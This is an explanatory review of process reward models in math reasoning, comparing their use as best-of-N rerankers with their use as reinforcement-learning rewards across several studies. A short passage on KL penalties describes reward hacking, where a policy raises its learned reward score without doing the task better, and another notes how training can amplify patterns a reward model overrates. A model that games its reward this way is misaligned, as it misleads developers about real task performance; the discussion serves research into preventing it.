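# Process reward models as rerankers and as training rewards: do the gains carry over?

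## What is the difference between selecting answers with a process reward model and training on one?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's solution. Much of the work on PRMs is on math, because a math solution breaks into short steps and ends in an answer that a program can check. The PRM is usually a language model too, fine-tuned to output a number between 0 and 1 at the end of each step.

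Developers use these scores in two ways. In reranking, or best-of-N selection, they draw many solutions to the same problem from a finished language model, called the generator, and return the one with the best score. The generator's weights don't change. In policy training, they use the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the weights of the language model, called the policy, so that highly rewarded solutions become more likely. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of PRMs in roughly the same way, into test-time uses, of which reranking was the first, and reinforcement learning. Much of the case for PRMs rests on reranking. Whether the same scores also make a good reward is a separate question, because the two procedures use them differently.

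### What a step score means

The usual alternative to a PRM is an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only from whether final answers were right. To train one, a researcher samples solutions to problems with known answers, marks each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and fits a model to predict the mark. The ORM then gives a whole solution a single score. A verifiable reward requires no learned model, because a program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this the success reward in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. An ORM's score in effect estimates the verifiable reward, which is useful when nobody knows the answer.

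Checking only the final answer misses solutions that make a mistake in the middle but still end on the right number. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, therefore reported a trace error alongside the usual error rate. Trace error is the share of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong reasoning step.

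PRMs score the steps of a solution, but they differ in what their scores estimate. Uesato and colleagues trained a PRM whose score for a step estimates the probability that the steps so far are correct. Their annotators marked the first step with a major mistake in each solution. Every step before it got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect".

Having people check solutions step by step is slow and expensive, so *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps by sampling instead. For each step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution from that point eight times, and a program checks the eight answers. The "soft" label is the fraction of answers that are correct, and the "hard" label is 1 if any are correct and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. These are called Monte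 Carlo labels because they are estimated by repeated random sampling. A PRM trained on them estimates whether the correct answer is still reachable from a given step.

A step that is correct often leaves the right answer within the completer's reach, but either can hold without the other. A completer may repair a mistake, which gives a wrong step a good label, or fail on the rest of a hard problem, which gives a correct step a bad one. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward model should judge the current step, whereas Monte Carlo labels train what reinforcement learning calls a value model, which predicts future success. The labels also depend on the completer, since a stronger one can reach the right answer from steps where a weaker one would fail.

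### Selecting a solution

In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N solutions, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, evaluated their reward models this way and did not use them to train the generator.

A PRM gives several scores per solution, but ranking needs one. An aggregation rule combines the step scores into a solution score, and three are common: the minimum, the product and the last score. For a solution with three steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the minimum is 0.8, the product is about 0.68 and the last score is 0.95. Taking the minimum rates a solution by its weakest step. The product estimates the probability that every step is correct, and it is lower for longer solutions even when their steps score the same: ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60 and twenty to 0.36.

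The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. The minimum and the product suit scores for correctness, because each step can add a new mistake. A score for reachability already reflects all the earlier steps, so multiplying such scores counts the same doubt several times. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last score is the better choice for reachability. In their tests, it beat the minimum and the product for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while PRMs trained on the judgements of people or of another language model did better with the minimum or the product. Wang and colleagues had used the minimum with Monte Carlo labels. But at the final step no steps remain, so the last score only estimates whether the answer is right, which is what an ORM does. Zhang and colleagues accept that using a PRM this way departs from its purpose.

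Selection can also choose among final answers instead of individual solutions. Majority voting needs no reward model and returns the most common final answer among the N samples. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total. If one wrong solution scores 0.9 and three right ones score 0.6 each, best-of-N returns the wrong solution, but weighted voting returns the right answer, 1.8 to 0.9. Uesato and colleagues, who sampled 96 solutions per problem, found that weighted voting cut the error by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring solution. Voting works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for integers and hard for proofs or essays.

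### Training a policy

In policy training the scores go into the weights. The policy writes solutions, each receives a reward, and an update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Most methods start from the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, estimate by averaging over a batch of samples. In simplified notation the estimate is

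$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here π is the policy and θ its weights, x is the problem and the text so far, y is the next piece of text, and i indexes the n samples in the batch. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage A, which measures how much better the solution or step did than some baseline. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, with a larger change the further A is from zero.

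The advantage is calculated from the return, the total reward credited to a step, normally the sum of the rewards from that step onward. A verifiable reward is given only once, at the end, so every step has the same return. A PRM can give a reward at every step. If three steps receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their returns are 2.4, 1.5 and 0.7, and a fourth step with a positive score would raise all three.

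Schulman and colleagues' proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far each round of updates can move the policy. Reusing a batch of samples for several updates saves effort, but doing so with the plain gradient tends to wreck the policy. PPO compares the new probability of each piece of text with the old one and stops rewarding further movement once the ratio has shifted by a set amount, such as 20 per cent, in the favoured direction. Its baseline normally comes from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict returns. Wang and colleagues trained with PPO and gave a reward from their PRM at the end of each step.

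Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward as a baseline, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to the division because it gives extra weight to problems on which the rewards barely vary, such as those the policy almost always or almost never solves. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but skips the division.

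Expert iteration is the training method closest to reranking. The policy writes many candidates, a selection rule picks some, the policy is fine-tuned to imitate them, and the cycle repeats. Uesato and colleagues ran up to five such rounds. With an ORM, they picked the best of 96 whole solutions. With a PRM, they generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best, and repeated this until the solution was finished. The policy trains only on the selected candidates, so it makes no difference how much higher they scored than the others, and the rejected candidates are discarded without being penalized.

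A policy trained on a learned reward can write text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It guards against reward hacking, in which the reward score rises but the policy does the task no better. The penalty subtracts from the reward β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. Liu and colleagues explain that this keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. They omit the penalty when the reward is verifiable, because a check against the answer key stays accurate as the policy changes. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists this dependence on the reward model first among the limitations of PPO with learned rewards.

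### The same three solutions, used both ways

Suppose a language model writes three solutions to one problem, and only the first and third reach the right answer. For both selection and training, each solution's score is the lowest score the PRM gives any of its steps. These scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. The baseline for training is the group's mean score, 0.633.

| Solution | Final answer | Minimum step score | Best-of-3 selection | Advantage from the PRM score | Advantage from a verifiable reward |
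|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.8 | returned | +0.167 | +0.333 |
| B | wrong | 0.4 | discarded | −0.233 | −0.667 |
| C | right | 0.7 | discarded | +0.067 | +0.333 |

Reranking returns A and discards B and C. Training uses all three answers. It pushes A up, pushes B down harder, and pushes C up slightly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would stretch the three advantages to about +0.98, −1.37 and +0.39 without changing their signs. The verifiable reward is the same for A and C because both are correct, but the PRM scores A higher. Reranking returns A whether that difference carries real information about the reasoning or only noise.

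If the scores change to 0.99, 0.01 and 0.02, the order is still A, C, B, so reranking again returns A. But the mean is now 0.34, and the advantages become +0.65, −0.33 and −0.32. Training now lowers the probability of C, a right solution, almost as much as that of B, the wrong one. Selection depends only on the order of the scores. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) relies on this when it treats ranking by a score and ranking by its logarithm as equivalent, since the logarithm preserves order. The policy gradient also depends on the sizes of the scores, which a reward model can get badly wrong even when it gets the order right.

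Besides this sensitivity to size, the two uses differ in three ways. Selection leaves the generator unchanged, so a bad choice by the PRM on one problem doesn't affect the solutions generated for the next. In training, a bad score changes the policy's weights and therefore the solutions it writes next, which the PRM then scores. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* describes the risk that a learned reward fitted only once, to the starting policy, will keep rewarding cues that no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. The paper's remedy is to refit the reward as the policy changes.

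Selection also happens once per problem, so a flaw in the PRM can at most promote the wrong solution among N samples from the original generator. Training repeats sampling, scoring and updating many times. If the PRM slightly overrates a pattern, each update makes that pattern slightly more common, and later samples contain more of it to reward.

Finally, there is no answer key at test time, so a PRM used as a reranker has to beat majority voting or an ORM, which also lack the answer. Training problems usually come with answers, so a PRM used as a reward is compared with, or added to, a nearly exact check. Gao and colleagues, for example, add a weighted sum of the step scores to the verifiable reward and subtract the KL penalty. A PRM's improvement over a stated alternative is called its reranking gain when it selects answers and its training gain when it serves as a reward. The alternative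 is seldom the same in both cases. A PRM that is much better than voting at identifying the right answer has a reranking gain, but that ability may be worth nothing in training, where the answer is already known. Any training gain then has to come from the information in its step scores.

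## What do the reranking experiments show, and what do they leave out?

The best-known evidence for PRMs comes from Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who compared a PRM with an ORM on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They built the generator and both reward models from the base version of GPT-4. They briefly fine-tuned the generator on solutions with correct answers so that it would write one step per line, then kept it fixed. They acknowledge this limit: "We do not attempt to improve the generator with reinforcement learning (RL)."

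### The PRM800K labels

To train the PRM, the team paid people to mark the steps in the generator's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for doubtful cases, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution, and in about 95% of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because 4,500 of those problems came from MATH's test set, the team tested only on the remaining 500 test problems.

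"Let's Verify Step by Step" mostly gave labellers solutions that its current best PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and it retrained the PRM between rounds. Each of these solutions contains at least one mistake that the PRM had missed, so labelling it is more useful for training than labelling an obvious failure. This selection also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers, and only 14.2% of the solutions end in the right one. Even so, 73.1% of the steps are correct, because a wrong solution usually begins with several good steps.

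### PRM, ORM and majority voting on MATH

With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct answer on 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more samples, since a bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores highly. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same samples.

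Lightman and colleagues then tried both reward models on recent tests that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining: three Advanced Placement (AP) science and math exams and the AMC math contests. Here each method had 100 solutions per question to choose from.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
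| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam, although it beat voting by three questions in calculus. The ORM did worse than voting on all three AP exams. The exam questions are still close to the training problems, so the test covers a modest change of subject.

### A fairer comparison at small scale

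The large-scale result does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different data. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, which includes deliberately selected wrong solutions. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set that was about ten times as large and did not overlap with PRM800K. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have put it at a disadvantage because so few of those solutions are right, and mixing in random solutions did not improve it. The ORM was also at a disadvantage because its final-answer labels counted solutions as correct even when they reached the right answer by luck.

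People could not relabel everything at a reasonable cost, so the team used the large PRM as the labeller for much smaller models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three kinds of reward model on the same solutions:

- a PRM with the large PRM's step labels, up to the first mistake;
- an ORM with one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if every step passed;
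- an ORM with one label per solution from checking the final answer.

In best-of-500 selection, the small PRM beat both ORMs at every training set size. The ORM trained on the large PRM's labels also beat the one trained on final answers, so right answers reached by faulty reasoning had been hurting the latter. The paper's most informative comparison is between the small PRM and the ORM trained on the large PRM's labels, because both learned from the same labeller and the same solutions, and the PRM's only extra information was the location of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues think this explains the gain, since an ORM has to infer which part of a failed solution went wrong. But because the labeller was a model, the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain with the errors that human labellers make.

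### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, instead of any route to the right answer. Since process supervision also performed better, they called the tax negative. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), repeated the claim with the qualification "at least in the math domain".

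The evidence for the claim was the best-of-N graph on MATH, which shows that a reward model trained on step labels picks right answers more often than one trained on final answers. The safety argument, however, is about a policy, which is supposed to learn approved ways of reasoning when its reward depends on every step. The announcement says process supervision "directly trains the model" to reason this way, but the team had not trained a policy with either reward model. They also graded the selected solutions only by final answer, so the graph doesn't measure how sound the reasoning was. A test of the alignment tax would train one policy on each kind of reward and compare both their accuracy and their reasoning.

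OpenAI also said that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside math. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this for reranking in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. Using reward models trained on PRM800K, they reproduced the PRM's lead over the ORM on math. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 domains, the two performed about equally well. The most reliable reward model across all the domains was a generative ORM, which writes out a check of the whole solution before giving its verdict. A generative PRM, which writes out a verdict on each step, was not competitive.

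Lee and colleagues offer two reasons, solution length and label quality. Length matters because a PRM can make a mistake at every step. If it wrongly fails 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a flawless ten-step solution passes every check 82% of the time and a flawless fifty-step solution only 36% of the time. PRMs that stop at the first mistake also fail solutions that later correct it. As for the labels, a language model produced those for the 14 domains, and when the researchers added noise to the human labels in math, the ordinary PRM did much worse. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that PRMs would lead in law or medicine if the labels were as careful as PRM800K's, but such labels are expensive, and the researchers had none to test.

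### What best-of-N gives credit for

Best-of-N accuracy depends only on final answers, which makes it an odd test for a model meant to judge steps. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, had people check solutions with correct final answers from a 7-billion-parameter math model. About 5% of those on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, contained a wrong step, as did about 43% of those on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. A PRM that catches such a step gives the solution a low score and may pass over a right answer, so it can end up with lower best-of-N accuracy than a PRM that misses the step.

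The team trained PRMs of the same size on three kinds of label. They measured best-of-8 accuracy over seven benchmarks and performance on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of the step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
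|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three PRMs rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. The best-of-8 differences are small enough that the reversal could be chance, but the ProcessBench differences are large and don't show up in the best-of-8 scores. All three PRMs also scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2%. Training on PRM800K labels had produced a reranker that clearly beat voting with GPT-4 models and 1,860 samples, but it did not do so with a small PRM, a generator already specialized in math, and eight samples.

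Developers who tune PRMs for best-of-N may end up with something close to an ORM. In four of the published PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step, which contains the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The minimum rule ranks each solution by its lowest step score, so it ranks those solutions by their final step alone.

They then built a better PRM by keeping only training solutions on which Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. Their 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, against 38.9 for an ORM of the same size. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM scored 69.3% and the ORM 68.9%. In best-of-64, on a different mix of benchmarks, the ORM led by 60.5% to 59.2%, but only because it solved 11 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and the PRM solved 7. Being twice as good at finding mistakes thus gave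 the PRM almost no advantage in reranking. They could not say whether it would help more in training, and they list the use of PRMs in reinforcement learning among the questions they left unexplored.

### Overrated solutions and the limit on N

Approving wrong steps, by contrast, does make a PRM less accurate as a reranker. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) attribute this error partly to imbalanced data such as PRM800K, where nearly three in four steps are correct. On PRMBench, another test of step judgement, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of wrong ones.

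They also prove a limit for a simplified case. Suppose a reward model only passes or fails each solution, and best-of-N returns one of those that pass. Let p be the share of the generator's solutions that are right and a the share of wrong solutions that the reward model passes. If it passes every right solution, then as N grows the accuracy approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,a}$$

With p = 0.3 and a = 0.1, the limit is 81%, and more samples will not raise it. If a is zero, accuracy approaches 100% even when the reward model fails many right solutions, because some right solution eventually passes. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting right solutions only slows selection down, but this holds only when no wrong solution passes. If the reward model in the example also fails half of the right solutions, the limit drops from 81% to 68%. Real PRMs give graded scores, so a right solution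 can still outrank a wrong one that also scores well. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting accuracy.

### The aggregation rule

In Lightman and colleagues' experiments, the rule for combining step scores made little difference to accuracy. The product gave 78.2%, the minimum gave 77.6%, and counting neutral steps as negative changed either figure by less than a point. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, shows that two rules can have similar accuracy even when they often choose different solutions. He compared the product with the geometric mean, which adjusts the product for the number of steps, using the same pools of 32 solutions and the same step scores. With a Qwen PRM, the two rules chose different solutions on 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH problems. Yet both got 447 answers right on GSM8K, and on MATH the product got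 372 and the geometric mean 369.

The product favours shorter solutions, so it tends to rise when a step is removed. In Zheng's example, a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Removing the third step raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65, a gain of 43%, but raises the geometric mean by only 5%. To test the effect in practice, Zheng deleted one step from a solution, had the PRM rescore the shortened version, put it into the pool, and checked whether the selected solution changed. Across seven reward models and two benchmarks, the selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of them, but small and inconclusive for the Qwen PRM.

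A different selection is not necessarily worse. When human raters compared solutions chosen from the unedited pools, the majority had no preference in 374 of 420 cases. The aggregation rule therefore often matters little for reranking when only the selected solution's final answer is needed.

### Reranking with outcome labels in 2026

Recent work makes the case for step labels in reranking weaker still. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a PRM on a few step labels and many outcome labels together. Their method, RSP, tracks the probability v that the reasoning is currently free of uncorrected errors. For each step the model estimates a break probability b, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability r, that it fixes an earlier error:

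$$v_t = v_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-v_{t-1})\,r_t$$

If v is 0.2 after a suspected mistake, a step with b = 0.1 and r = 0.8 raises it to 0.82. Step labels train v at the steps people have marked, and outcome labels train its final value. Because the final value depends on all the earlier ones, outcome labels also adjust the estimates for earlier steps.

Gan and colleagues tested reward models on 500 MATH problems with six generators, averaging over values of N from 8 to 128. A single random solution was right 64.4% of the time.

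| Reward model | Labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | a fifth of PRM800K | 69.1% | 56.6 |
| Outcome-supervised value model | outcomes only | 73.9% | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | many more step labels | 74.1% | 70.5 |
| RSP | a fifth of PRM800K, plus outcomes | 74.4% | 65.8 |

The value model in the second row picks answers almost as well as the best PRMs but is by far the worst at finding errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard PRM, because the researchers ranked solutions by the last step's score, and Zhang and colleagues had found that PRMs trained on human labels do better with the minimum or product of all the steps' scores.

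The standard PRM did worst with a generator distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model that often revises its own work. Using the PRM to select solutions gave 46.0% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for picking one at random. PRM800K's labels end at the first mistake, so a PRM that is trained on them gets few examples of solutions that recover from one, which probably explains part of the drop.

Gan and colleagues also trained RSP without step labels. Its best-of-N accuracy fell by 0.2 points and its ProcessBench score by 9.6, so a developer looking only at best-of-N would see almost no reason to pay for step labels.

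## What did the first studies that tried both uses find?

Two early papers used PRMs both to rerank answers and to train a policy, but their training results conflict. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found a PRM slightly better than an ORM as a reranker. But when each trained policy wrote a single answer, the one trained with the PRM made more errors than the one trained with the ORM. A year later, Wang and colleagues found that their PRM, Math-Shepherd, beat an ORM in both uses. Uesato's team trained with expert iteration, which is close to reranking, while Wang's team used PPO with a reward after every step.

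### A PRM and an ORM on grade-school math

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. Most of their policies began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate the dataset's worked solutions. They reranked with score-weighted voting over 96 samples. They reported errors on 1,319 test problems, so lower figures are better.

Majority voting with the fine-tuned model gave a wrong answer on 22.3% of the problems. Reranking with the ORM cut this to 14.8%, and with the PRM to 14.1%. As a reranker, the PRM therefore beat the ORM by 0.7 percentage points, or about nine problems.

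The team then trained the fine-tuned policy further in three ways, by having it imitate its own solutions that reached the right answer, solutions chosen by the ORM, or solutions chosen by the PRM. The table gives the final-answer error of each resulting policy. In greedy decoding, the model writes a single solution, always taking the most probable next piece of text, so no voting or reward model helps choose the answer.

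| Policy | Greedy | Majority voting | Reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% (ORM), 14.1% (PRM) |
| Trained on right final answers | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% (ORM) |
| Trained with the ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% (ORM) |
| Trained with the PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% (PRM) |

With greedy decoding, the policy trained with the PRM scores 3.2 points below the one trained with the ORM and only 0.6 points above the one trained using checked final answers. So the ORM did more than the PRM to improve the policy's single most likely solution. With majority voting over 96 samples, the PRM and ORM policies are about level, and the PRM policy's lead over the final-answer policy grows to 2.6 points.

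The PRM's small reranking advantage also did not carry over to less familiar problems. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, the fine-tuned model's error rate was 67.6% with majority voting, 65.4% with ORM reranking and 67.7% with PRM reranking.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Part of the case for step labels is that they may lead to sounder reasoning, which final-answer error doesn't measure. To estimate trace error, Uesato and colleagues took 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model and had two people check each one. One flawed solution correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but stated along the way that "there are 2 days in a day".

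The raters often disagreed, so the team gave a range for each trace error. The lower end counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found a mistake, and the upper end counts it if either did. Some policies in the table started from "few-shot" prompting, in which the model sees five worked examples but never trains on human-written solutions.

| Policy | Selection | Trace error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
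| Few-shot, trained on right final answers | voting | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Fine-tuned, trained on right final answers | voting | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Fine-tuned only | voting | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Few-shot, trained on right final answers | ORM | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Few-shot, trained with the ORM | ORM | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Fine-tuned only | ORM | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Fine-tuned only | PRM | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
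| Fine-tuned, trained on right final answers | ORM | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% |
| Fine-tuned, trained with the ORM | ORM | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Fine-tuned, trained with the PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

Reranking with either reward model reduced the fine-tuned policy's trace error from 11.4% to about 4%. Further training hardly changed the error. The last five rows are within one point of each other, or two solutions out of 200, and their ranges overlap almost completely. The PRM-trained policy did no better than PRM reranking of the fine-tuned policy without further training.

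The team measured the reward-trained policies only after reranking, so the results don't show how sound their reasoning was without a reward model's help. The best evidence that training itself improved the reasoning comes from the few-shot policies. After ORM reranking, the one trained on final answers had a trace error of 12.4% and the one trained with the ORM had 5.5%, a large gap, although the ranges overlap here too. The raters agreed on 87% of the solutions, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

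Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires either step-level feedback or a reward model that approximates it. They found that an ORM approximated this feedback even though it was trained without step labels.

### Why the PRM's training result is hard to interpret

The difference of 3.2 points in greedy error can't be attributed to the kind of label, because the two training runs differed in other ways. The ORM selected whole solutions, while the PRM selected step by step. Uesato and colleagues found step-by-step selection weaker at test time, when it raised the final-answer error by about one point with the PRM and three with the ORM. One of them read the failures and found that all 96 candidates for a step often contained the same mistake, so the reward model had no good option. Whole solutions varied more, because small differences in early steps led to different continuations.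 The step-by-step search may therefore have led the PRM to supply worse examples to imitate. The team did not train a policy on whole solutions chosen by the PRM, which would have settled the question.

The team also trained the two reward models on very different amounts of data. They trained the ORM on about 680,000 solutions, 96 sampled for each of about 7,100 training problems. For the PRM, they had only 1,560 human-labelled solutions to 530 problems. Because they had so few labels, they started the PRM from the trained ORM's weights and adjusted them at a low learning rate. The PRM was in effect an ORM with some correction from step labels, so one would expect similar reranking results.

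The team ran five rounds of training and chose as its final policies those from the round with the lowest test error after reranking, or after voting if there was no reward model. This adds some noise and makes the trained policies look slightly better than they are. The greedy figures also come from rounds chosen for a different measure.

Because the experiment used expert iteration, it tested only how well a PRM picks examples to imitate. A PRM might do better or worse when its scores enter a policy gradient directly.

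### How an ORM learned to judge steps

The ORM in this experiment was trained to predict, after every step, whether the whole solution would end in the right answer. Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions on 162 solutions with human step labels and with labels based on the final answer. The ORM agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time.

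Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step four. The step labels are correct for the first three steps and incorrect for the last two, while the outcome labels are incorrect for all five. At step two, the ORM's input contains only sound reasoning, with no sign of the later mistake. Most sound beginnings lead to right answers, so the ORM predicts success, which matches the step label but contradicts the outcome label.

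Unpredictable later mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because even at the last step the ORM agreed more with the step labels than with the outcome labels. At that step, the two labels differ only when wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it is easier for the ORM to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer itself and compare it with the one given. They warn that this may be particular to math, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

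In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) found that the effect depends on the model and the task. They point out that an ORM's mid-solution score estimates how likely the policy that produced its training data is to succeed from there. If that policy nearly always fails at division, the ORM gives a division problem a low score before the first step. On GSM8K, with 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, ORMs judged 74% and 73% of steps correctly, while reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels reached 79% and 81%. On SVAMP, which has easier problems, the gap was only one or two points. The test labels came from the same sampling method as the Monte Carlo training labels, which gave those reward models some advantage.

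The ORMs in *GLoRe* were nevertheless better at predicting whether final answers were right (82% and 85%, against 79% and 80%), and they were slightly better rerankers. An ORM that has learned that the policy is bad at division can use this to predict final answers, even if it also leads the ORM to mark sound steps as wrong.

An ORM thus learns more about steps when the model is large and the problems are easy. The DeepMind experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school problems, so its ORM was an unusually strong alternative to a PRM. This may also explain why training with the ORM beat training on checked answers, even though the ORM only approximates that check. Uesato and colleagues think the ORM gave higher scores to solutions that reached the right answer through correct reasoning. But their answer-checking method trained the model on one randomly chosen correct solution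 per problem, while the ORM method used the highest-scoring of 96, so the difference may be due as much to stricter selection.

### Math-Shepherd: a PRM ahead in both uses

Wang and colleagues avoided the imbalance in data by generating step labels automatically through sampling. They trained the ORM and the PRM on the same solutions, about 170,000 for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The PRM still had more information, since each step label came from eight extra attempts to finish the solution. The automatic labels agreed with human judgement up to 86% of the time in a check of 160 steps.

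Their main reranking results come from generators with 34 to 70 billion parameters, and their PPO results from models with 7 billion. The reward models were LLaMA2-70B and LLemma-34B for those reranking tests and Mistral-7B for training. A less prominent reranking test used Mistral-7B as both generator and reward model, matching one of the training runs. The table gives the PRM's margin over the ORM in percentage points.

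| Use | Generator or policy | Reward model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | LLaMA2-70B | LLaMA2-70B for GSM8K, LLemma-34B for MATH | +1.4 | +4.1 |
| Best-of-256 | LLemma-34B | same | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Best-of-256 | DeepSeek-67B | same | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Best-of-256 | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| PPO, greedy decoding | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | +2.3 | +1.7 |
| PPO, greedy decoding | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | +2.4 | +0.8 |

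For Mistral-7B, PPO with the PRM raised greedy accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while PPO with the ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%. The PRM beat the ORM by 2.3 and 1.7 points in training, about twice its 0.9-point margins in reranking with the same base model. Accuracy was higher under reranking, which left less room for improvement, but the difference between training and reranking is similar when the margins are measured as a share of the ORM's errors. On GSM8K, the PRM made about 6.5% fewer errors than the ORM in reranking and 12.6% fewer in training.

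This is the best early evidence that a PRM's advantage carries over to training, but the PPO runs also differed in how often they gave rewards. The ORM gave one at the end of the solution, while the PRM gave one after each step. The gain could come from better scores, more frequent rewards, or both. A run that gave the PRM's score only at the end would have separated the two.

Wang and colleagues also did not run PPO with checked answers as the reward, although every training question had a known answer. Their closest comparison is rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which they sampled eight solutions per question from the starting model and trained it to imitate the correct ones. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH. RFT drew its samples before training and never penalized wrong solutions, so the gap between its results and PPO's reflects the training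 method as well as the reward. These runs therefore can't establish whether the PRM was a better reward than a simple check of the answer.

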